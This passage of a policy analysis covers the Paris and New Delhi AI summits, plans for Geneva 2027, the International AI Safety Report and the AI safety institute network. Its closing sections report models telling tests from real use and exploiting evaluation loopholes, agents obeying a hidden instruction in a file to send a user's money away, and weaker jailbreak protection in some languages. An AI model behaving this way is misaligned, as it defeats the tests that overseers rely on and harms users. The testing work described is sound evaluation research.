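The complaints don't explain why Britain refused to sign. Governments often endorse texts they consider too weak, and Vallance and Twycross both said that Britain agreed with "much of" the statement, which was not binding. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to identify what exactly in the statement the government disagreed with. Unofficial explanations made the reason less clear. The report reposted by Unique Tokens quoted a person close to the British government who thought the wording "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of saying that it required too little. A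 British government source quoted by PYMNTS mentioned specific language that Britain had been unable to change. The minister responsible for AI said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

The rival explanation is that Britain followed Washington. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little strategic room except to be "downstream of US". City AM reported that the day before the refusal, when the American objections were already public, Kyle called the United States an "unignorable force" and said Britain was still negotiating. The next day, Starmer's spokesperson denied any link and said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". The claim not to know is hard to take literally, although the Americans may not have formally told Britain their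 reasons. Britain also had a reason to avoid a quarrel, because Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

Britain's economic policy is another possible explanation for its refusal to sign. A month earlier, the government had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan by Clifford, who had helped run the Bletchley summit. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the plan's vision of Britain as an "AI Superpower" by 2030. Downing Street said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", which Britain could have adopted without US influence.

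The evidence that Britain copied the American decision is circumstantial. It is more likely that the American refusal made a British one easier. Ministers had real objections to the text, and with the United States staying out, they could refuse without being alone or annoying their most important ally. If the United States had signed, Britain would probably have accepted the same text.

### What the refusals meant for safety cooperation

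Several advocates of more cooperation on severe risks also opposed the statement. The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Tegmark, had called for a new international architecture in 2023, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text was vague and unambitious. Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain had not signed and agreed with Britain's explanation. Neither signing nor refusing changed what work on severe risks a government had committed to.

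To show that it was still involved, Britain joined the summit's coalition on sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity. Vallance promised that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits. Days after Paris, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which matched its complaint that the summit had neglected security.

The American position is harder to interpret. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote after the summit that the British and American institutes were still working together on testing, and that the United States still chaired the international network of such institutes. But Vance warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He did not name China, but his warning was a more serious obstacle to cooperation between the two leading AI powers than the American refusal to sign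 the Paris text.

China's signature is weak evidence for the same reason. Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries on AI security, and Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on reducing risks. But endorsing the statement did not commit China to limit its developers or share information about them.

### Money, coalitions and a new foundation

The largest results were two investment plans, neither of them for safety. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. Wildeford pointed out that it was unclear how France would spend the money or over how many years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion initiative, with €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and €50 billion from the Commission.

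Public-interest AI got much less money. Nine countries founded the platform announced in the statement: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform is meant to support shared data, open models, audits, computing power and training. Wildeford describes Current AI, the new foundation for this work, as a way to help lower-income countries use AI for development. It started with $400 million and hoped to reach $2 billion or more. Even $2 billion is only about 2% of the investment announced for France, but $400 million was large by the summits' standards. The biggest fund announced at Bletchley for wider concerns was £80 million.

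France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU also led a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The head of the IEA said its observatory on energy, AI and data centres would open on 10 April, so this was one of the few promises from Paris with a date. China announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute.

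### Critics and defenders

Wildeford's main criticism was that the Paris summit did not take "a single step" toward getting governments to agree on where AI is heading and what they want from companies, which he thought only a summit could do. He predicted that France would regret pushing the science report into a side event. He also credited the summit with prompting several companies to publish safety commitments beforehand, even though safety was not on its agenda.

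Others were just as disappointed. Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", and *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) collected similar reactions to the declaration from experts at the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

Defenders of the Paris summit argue that Bletchley's agenda was too narrow. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the summit's steering committee, presents the move away from safety as a deliberate widening of the subject. Organisations that work on present harms welcomed parts of the summit. Müller and Spielkamp, who run the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, credited it with bringing the sustainability of AI into international politics (*AI Action Summit in Paris*). Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* praised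 the reference to information integrity but regretted the lack of concrete measures.

Defenders of the summit can also point to participation. More than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts contributed to the consultations beforehand, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, and the list of endorsing countries was twice as long as Bletchley's. However, 27 of the 58 countries were EU member states, and 21 of those had been represented at Bletchley only through the EU. Fifteen of the other 31, including Mexico, South Africa, Senegal, Morocco, Thailand and Kazakhstan, had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit, though one of the 15, New Zealand, had joined it in 2024. Participation did widen, especially counting the African Union Commission, but by much less than a doubling.

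An invitation also did not guarantee influence. Caroli wrote that everyone apart from industry and investors seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities*, compared hosting a summit to hosting the Olympics, which raises a country's profile, and argued that the way outside groups take part needed redesigning. One participant in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought governments had missed the chance to address the global inequalities AI contributes to, which was supposed to be one of the summit's strengths.

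Kak returned as a delegate, this time with Sarah Myers West, her co-director at the AI Now Institute. Their *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* described the summit's original purpose as interrupting the hype around AI with a vision of technology in the public interest. They feared that a "false urgency" about an AI arms race would eclipse that purpose, and that governments and companies were setting the terms of the race in private. This is the most damaging criticism for the defenders, because it comes from people who had wanted a broader agenda. France gave less time to severe risks, but much of the attention went to investment rather than to the harms that Bletchley's critics had complained about.

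Critics also disagreed about what should come next. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because of the lack of tangible results, and would rather focus on UN processes and other existing bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want to restore the Bletchley agenda at the Indian summit, because he thought that combining extreme risks, economic growth and inclusion in one meeting would produce weak results on all of them. He proposed separate channels for severe risks, starting with joint British and American testing and later including other countries with advanced AI. He expected Washington to accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more easily because it would not require broad regulation. But most countries would have no say in these channels at first, although they would be exposed to the same models.

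## New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, or developing world. More than 300,000 people registered and over 20 heads of government attended, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing by a consultancy that advises companies on dealing with governments. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the final declaration, in which governments named no severe risks.

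### India's aims and the word "impact"

The summit's stated goal was to shift the global conversation about AI towards "demonstrable impact", with a focus on inclusive growth, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. In practice, many panels were about how to get banks, hospitals and farms to adopt AI. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, said the government had opened the event to the public to democratise it and give more people access to leading thinkers, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

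The summit's motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, said no credible summit in the West would have chosen it, and liked that it made welfare and happiness respectable subjects. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in April that the series had begun with existential risk and had become "something quite different" by the New Delhi summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director who led the American delegation, welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but suspected that the new names were mostly cosmetic.

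India also wanted investment. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion for AI and advanced technology over the next two years. Nolan reported that two Indian conglomerates pledged $210 billion between them, Reliance over seven years and Adani by 2035. Those timetables are much longer than Vaishnaw's, so it is unclear how much of the money will arrive by 2028.

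Another aim was to rely less on foreign technology, which people at the summit called "AI sovereignty". IAPS found that governments used the phrase for different things. India meant building its own models, France meant not depending on a few powerful suppliers, and the United States meant that countries should adopt American chips and models and run them under local control. A country that takes the American offer may get good AI sooner, but it still depends on the supplier. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs its own access to "the turn-on and turn-off button".

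The size of the event caused problems. Perrigo described road closures, long queues and delegates who could not reach their own panels. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke in a hall that was more than half empty because organisers had restricted entry at short notice. Perrigo thought the summit was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and Brookings called it more of a trade show than a policy conference.

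### The declaration

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, which India called *chakras*. For each theme, governments state a general aim and mention one or more voluntary projects. The table follows the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Theme | General aim | Voluntary project |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Make AI more affordable and accessible to all countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
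| Economic growth and social good | Spread AI applications widely, including open-source ones | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Make AI secure, trustworthy and robust | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | Give researchers better access to AI infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
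| Access for social empowerment | Help people reach knowledge and services through AI | A platform for exchanging knowledge and methods |
| Human capital | Train workers and officials, and improve AI literacy | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Develop AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

Governments did not promise to join or fund any of these projects. They mostly just "take note of" them.

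The theme of secure and trusted AI comes closest to the original subject of the summits. Governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that leave room for innovation. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) linked the quoted line to worries ranging from misinformation to new pathogens. Governments named none of these dangers and assigned no work on them, though they may well have had them in mind.

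The words "risk", "safety", "governance" and "frontier" do not occur in the declaration. Governments did not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, or the promises about dangerous AI that they had made to each other at earlier summits. They also left out the companies' safety frameworks, the AI safety institutes and the scientific report that an earlier summit had commissioned, although Yoshua Bengio presented its new edition in New Delhi. They referred only to "existing international and other initiatives".

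Officials seem to have removed some stronger wording during the negotiations. DGA Group says the Trusted AI Commons began as the "AI Safety Commons", and that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, did not make it into the final text. It attributes the softening to external pressure but does not say from whom. The draft that the Council of the European Union sent to delegates on 10 February already used the new name for the commons, so negotiators must have agreed on it before the summit.

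The Trusted AI Commons could still be useful for safety. A shared collection of tests would help countries that cannot afford to develop their own, and the declaration does not prevent contributors from adding tests for dangerous capabilities. But the Commons had not opened to the public when DGA Group wrote its briefing in February, and the consultancy saw no other concrete progress on the standards and evaluations discussed at earlier summits.

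### Who signed, and when

India expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That day Vaishnaw said it had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped for more than 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The government then delayed publication by a day to collect more signatories.

On 21 February Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had joined the declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91 (IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026)). Colombia was probably the last to join, because it is missing from an earlier list of 89 names in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) but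 appears on the ministry's current list of 92. The current list consists of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Accounts give different totals (86, 88, 89, 91 or 92) mostly because they were written on different dates and some didn't count the two organisations.

The list includes every G7 country and every EU member state, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Hostile or warring governments could endorse the same text because it required so little of them.

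### Why the United States could sign

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered on 20 February, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A day later, India published the declaration with the United States among its signatories. The statement seems much less at odds with the US signature when read alongside the rest of the speech and the text of the declaration.

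Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control". He argued that rules for AI must be local because people in different countries have different needs. He also argued that a policy built around safety and "speculative risks" protects companies already ahead and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He criticised the UN's new dialogue on AI governance for its "general atmosphere of fear" and complained that a preoccupation with climate or equity becomes an excuse for central management.

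The declaration contains almost nothing that fits this description. It creates no authority and no rules, does not name the UN, and does not use the words "climate" or "equity". Governments promised to respect "national sovereignty" and repeatedly described their projects as voluntary. Their main subject was the spread of AI, which Kratsios also wanted. Because the text does not provide for any global governance, his rejection of global governance on Friday was consistent with his government's endorsement of the declaration on Saturday.

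The timing also makes a sudden change of mind less likely. The draft of 10 February was almost identical to the final version, and the Council of the European Union circulated the text for EU endorsement three days later. The American delegation therefore had time before Kratsios spoke to learn what it would be signing.

The signature partly conflicts with the speech, in which Kratsios told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". The declaration sets no duties, money or deadlines, so it could easily be called symbolic. The United States may have signed partly to please India, since either of two agreements with India was worth more to Washington than a dispute over the wording of a summit text. On the day of the speech, the two governments signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically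 friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips and counter Chinese AI.

Brookings read the American signature as a possible sign of openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. This reading is reasonable because the administration could have refused to sign, as it had in Paris. But Kratsios's remark that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks are needed, which Brookings cites as evidence, is weaker support than Brookings suggests. He was talking about how to earn the American public's trust in AI, not about agreements between countries.

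The signature is not evidence either way of whether the administration would cooperate on severe risks, because cooperation on those risks was not part of the text. A better test would be whether it would sign a voluntary, non-binding text that did name cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

The American offers in New Delhi were mostly commercial. Kratsios announced a scheme to fit foreign companies' products into packages of American technology, new financing for developing countries that buy those packages, and a volunteer corps to help install them. The offer closest to safety was an initiative on standards for AI agents, which he said should be industry-led, open and secure.

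The European Union and the United States endorsed the same text but described the summit very differently. The European Commission said in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) that the endorsement reaffirms a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The White House advertised the "rejection of global governance" in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). According to DGA Group, the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the projects because it thought they duplicated the UN's work.

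### Britain and China

Britain also signed. It had refused to sign the Paris statement, which it found lacking on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text mentions neither subject, so those complaints alone probably don't explain the refusal. This time Britain could sign alongside the United States.

China's signature is harder to interpret because its delegation did little else. Perrigo described China as "all but absent". According to IAPS, the delegation was smaller than the one in Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements. Its leader, Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, called for deeper cooperation on AI governance and praised open-source AI, but did not mention the international AI organisation that China had announced the previous year.

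The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain much of China's limited participation. Rivalry with India may also have contributed, and IAPS cites reports from before the summit that China planned to observe and learn without dominating the discussion. Both leading AI powers endorsed the declaration, but only the United States made much use of the meeting. DGA Group found the absence of Chinese companies particularly odd, because delegates from developing countries wanted cheap open models and Chinese developers are the main suppliers.

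### The companies' commitments

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, according to Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

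The first commitment is to share evidence about how people use AI. A company would analyse its records, remove information that identifies users, and publish combined results. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* says the evidence should help governments make policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. This could fill a gap, because a labour ministry cannot see from outside whether accountants use a chatbot to check their work or to replace a junior colleague. However, each company would be reporting on itself from data that outsiders do not have.

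The second promise is to test AI systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Companies and governments would work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise, with "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the promise the first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy for it.

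The two New Delhi promises are about learning how people use AI and making it work better for more of them. Neither would oblige a company to delay or withdraw anything, whatever it found. A developer could keep both and still release a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, the results of risk tests were supposed to affect whether a company released a model.

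Testing in more languages can reveal safety problems, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Bengali. DGA Group reads the commitment as extending safety testing to more languages. But the wording that Global Government Forum quotes is about "effectiveness" across languages and cultures, so a company could satisfy it by checking only whether its model gives good answers about crops or school lessons.

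IAPS called the commitments a "retreat" from Seoul. That describes the summit's priorities better than the companies' obligations, because all five global companies named above had signed the Seoul text and nothing they signed in New Delhi cancelled it. The New Delhi promises may be easier to keep than Seoul's because they suit the companies' commercial interests. India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, and a model that works well in Indian languages will sell better there.

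### How people judged the summit

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who had criticised both Bletchley and Paris, dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took its broad support as evidence against it, arguing that if the United States could refuse to sign in Paris and then sign in New Delhi, the agenda must be one that the AI industry approves of and not one that protects the public. The text supports her claim about public protection, since governments put no new duty on any company. Her inference from the number of signatories is weaker, because some governments may have signed to get their citizens cheaper access to AI, which is a public interest as well as a commercial one.

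Brookings gave that interest more weight. It said the focus had moved from safety to the spread of AI because much of the world wants to benefit from the technology and fears being excluded by high costs, regulation or unsuitable products. It also thought safety was still being discussed as a practical problem of testing and standards, in many sessions away from the leaders. One recurring difficulty there was that new models' abilities exceed what existing tests can measure.

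The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical than Kak. He told reporters that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. He wanted governments to build binding agreements on them. But a law based on the New Delhi commitments would only oblige companies to publish usage statistics and test their systems in more languages, so a binding agreement on safety would need different content.

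DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found that India's declaration had principles but no means of holding anyone to them, and recommended measurable indicators and transparency rules. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* similarly called for standardised monitoring of AI's effects. Without measures like these, nobody will be able to tell in Geneva whether a government has done what it endorsed.

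Some critics thought India had neglected the harms that would most directly affect its own people. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, power supply and the effect on artists. Job losses were a concern for India's very large software workforce because the executives on stage were promoting tools that write software.

### Interest in cooperation outside the official texts

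Several participants saw more interest in cooperation in New Delhi than the declaration suggests. Delegates spoke of growing interest in international cooperation on AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *AI adoption and jobs debated at India summit*. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, said that away from the cameras he saw "real hunger" among countries, companies and communities to build open AI together. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", and regretted that the official outcome included none of it.

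These impressions come from people who favour cooperation, but they had different goals for it. Surman wanted countries to build AI together so that they would depend less on a few American firms. Brakel wanted governments to reduce severe risks. A coalition could build AI together without doing anything to reduce those risks.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea his company had first put forward in 2023. He said the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AI with general human-level abilities could arrive within five years. The text governments produced at the end of the week reflected neither Altman's proposal nor these forecasts.

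Part of the new interest came from distrust of the United States. President Trump had threatened to take Greenland by force, and middle powers such as Canada and European countries were asking whether they could safely rely on American technology. Bengio said countries without a trustworthy partner should prepare a "Plan B". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought many Americans had not understood how much the dispute over Greenland had changed European attitudes.

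Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that these countries could do much. Companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in China, so other governments have little leverage to force a global conversation. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House thought that geopolitical conflict and commercial competition both discourage countries and companies from negotiating with each other. If Leicht is right, 90 signatures matter less than what the American and Chinese governments do. Middle powers can still fund tests, share evidence and set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they cannot decide what American and Chinese developers build.

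### The handover to Geneva

Switzerland offered in January 2026 to host the next summit, and its president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed the offer in New Delhi. The Swiss government had settled the financing by then, according to Swissinfo. The summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

On 12 August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council set out its plans in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two priorities are prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The Council put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of carrying out the plans. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of a scientific organisation that many governments fund and govern together.

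The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It will accept sponsors but has said their money will not influence the agenda or the political results. That assurance matters because critics have complained about the influence of large companies on the summits since Bletchley.

The host again lists safety among its priorities, but so far only as safe *use*. That could include severe risks, although some arise while a company is still developing a model, before anyone outside uses it. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July, he said he wanted the Geneva summit to stress the participation of developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical applications, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries, he also named arbitrary surveillance,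 disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He did not mention weapons or loss of control in the remarks La Télé reported.

Switzerland may also have difficulty getting the United States to sign a declaration in Geneva. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider told the same summit that this was a "pivotal moment for global AI governance". Rösti said in July that such governance should be practical and firmly based on human rights. The Americans signed the New Delhi declaration because it avoided this language, and Switzerland will have to decide how much of the language to give up to get them to sign again.

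Parmelin said Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, which also belongs to Pax Silica.

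## The shared science report and the network of AI safety institutes

Two projects from the summits have continued under every host: the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and the network of government institutes that study and test AI, which leaders proposed at Seoul. The declarations from Paris and New Delhi mention neither, but by then both had their own staff and meetings and could continue without leaders' attention. The report kept its focus on severe risks but lost the US government's backing. The United States stayed in the network, which dropped the word "safety" from its name.

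### Who writes the science report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person to an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts had "full discretion" over the content. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says the panel gives "technical feedback only".

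This differs from the IPCC, the climate panel Sunak took as his model. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow and can weaken the wording but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Governments cannot veto sentences in the AI report, but they have not formally accepted any of it either.

The report makes no policy recommendations because Britain ruled them out when it commissioned the work. This helps governments with opposing policies support the same document. Britain, China and the EU all backed the 2026 edition, although they regulate AI very differently. If the experts had recommended licences for developers or limits on open-weight models, some governments would probably have withdrawn their support. The disadvantage is that ministers can accept every finding and still disagree about what to do.

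Britain's institute published the first edition of the science report and coordinated the 30 countries involved, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute's staff share the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The science report has no budget set by treaty and no membership fees, so it depends on Britain continuing to pay for its part. None of the three permanent hosts that the Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2024 has taken over the report, and the UN has since created its own scientific panel.

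### What changed between editions

An interim edition of the report came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before New Delhi. The summits gave the experts a deadline, even when leaders made little use of the report.

In 2025 the organisers added shorter "Key Updates" because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first came out on 15 October, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November.

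The report's findings on biological weapons changed a lot between editions. In May 2024 the experts saw no strong evidence that existing models made such weapons easier to obtain than the internet already did. By the 2026 edition, several developers had paid to add safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, though that is much weaker than proof that they would.

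The experts also became less confident in safety tests. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. As a result, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They judged that evidence for several risks had grown substantially since the previous edition, and that methods for managing risk were improving but still insufficient.

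### Who backed it and who used it

The United States backed the 2025 edition of the report but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it was published. The advisory panel had members from 30 countries in November 2025 and 29 in February 2026, which is consistent with one country leaving. The figure of "more than 30" in press releases also includes international organisations.

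The American decision had little effect on the text, since panel members could only comment, but it did more damage to the report's standing. Governments had commissioned a shared account of the science, and the country where most frontier developers are based no longer endorsed it. This made China's support more important, though nominating a panel member did not commit China to act on the report.

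There is little evidence that governments have used the report. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to use assessments like it "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", a qualification that allows a large exception.

Better evidence would be a law, a budget or a testing requirement that officials justified by citing the report. Some officials probably use it as background reading, which would leave no public trace. It may be particularly useful to countries without their own AI institute. But a government can nominate an expert and welcome the findings without changing any of its policies.

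### How the network began

The Seoul Statement of Intent was also the network's founding document. Leaders wrote that the steps their institutes could take together "may include" creating joint tests, sharing information about particular models and their risks, and monitoring harms and safety incidents, but they did not promise any of these steps.

Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members of the network. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the American government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be the last of the ten initial members. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence", since it had attended the Bletchley summit.

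Just before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised members to work towards consensus on some safety practices, particularly the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. The network would then have worked on how to judge whether a company's thresholds were any good, a question governments had left open.

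The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. Their *Mission statement* (2024) describes the network as the start of "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The members planned to study risks and capabilities, develop common ways of testing models, agree on how to interpret the results and involve countries at all levels of development.

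The largest sum announced in San Francisco was more than $11 million, which governments and foundations committed to research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, AI-generated sexual images of children and impersonation scams. These harms are serious but mostly separate from the severe risks that had led to the first summit. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), South Korea offered $1.8 million a year for four years, and the United States designated $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

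Members also agreed that assessments of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria describe a good assessment but do not set a level of risk that should stop a release, so a developer could meet all six and still release a very dangerous model.

### Three joint tests

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the network published three joint tests. In each, members were more interested in how to test a model than in how the model performed.

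| Published | Led by | Models | What members tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to five kinds of harmful request in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Four unnamed models as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks |

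The first was a trial run with easy material. American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore's result was 89.9%, while the other two were around 95% and 96%. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported.

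On the reading test, the Americans scored the model at 82.7 and the British scored it at 73.3, because the Americans spent extra time refining their instructions to it. So two governments can honestly report different results for the same model. If they ever agree on a threshold for dangerous capabilities, they will also need to agree on how to run the test, or the same model could pass in one country and fail in another.

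In the second test, which was closer to safety, members translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked whether two open-weight models gave acceptable answers to requests involving privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

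A single English-speaking institute would have struggled to find this, because only a fluent reader would notice that a polite refusal in Telugu turns into advice. The figures are only indicative, because they come from one run per language and, in most languages, only a few people reviewed the models' answers.

The third test was on AI agents, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the largest so far. In the part led by Singapore, testers gave two agents simulated tools and tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. On average across languages, the better agent passed 46% of tasks and the weaker one passed 23%.

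In the tests reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. Around 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in one of these two ways. A low pass rate therefore reflects a mixture of dangerous and incompetent behaviour, and a more competent agent could score higher while remaining just as willing to commit fraud.

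Seah and colleagues also found cases, at least seven of them in English, in which an agent appeared to recognise that its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a false identity to apply for an American social security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. These cases are a small example of the problem in the 2026 science report, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

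Testers from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models on the hacking tasks under different settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated what the models could do.

Members also tried using two other AI models as judges, which would make large tests much cheaper. The judges disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and they were too lenient in most languages. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

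### Who ran the tests, and who was missing

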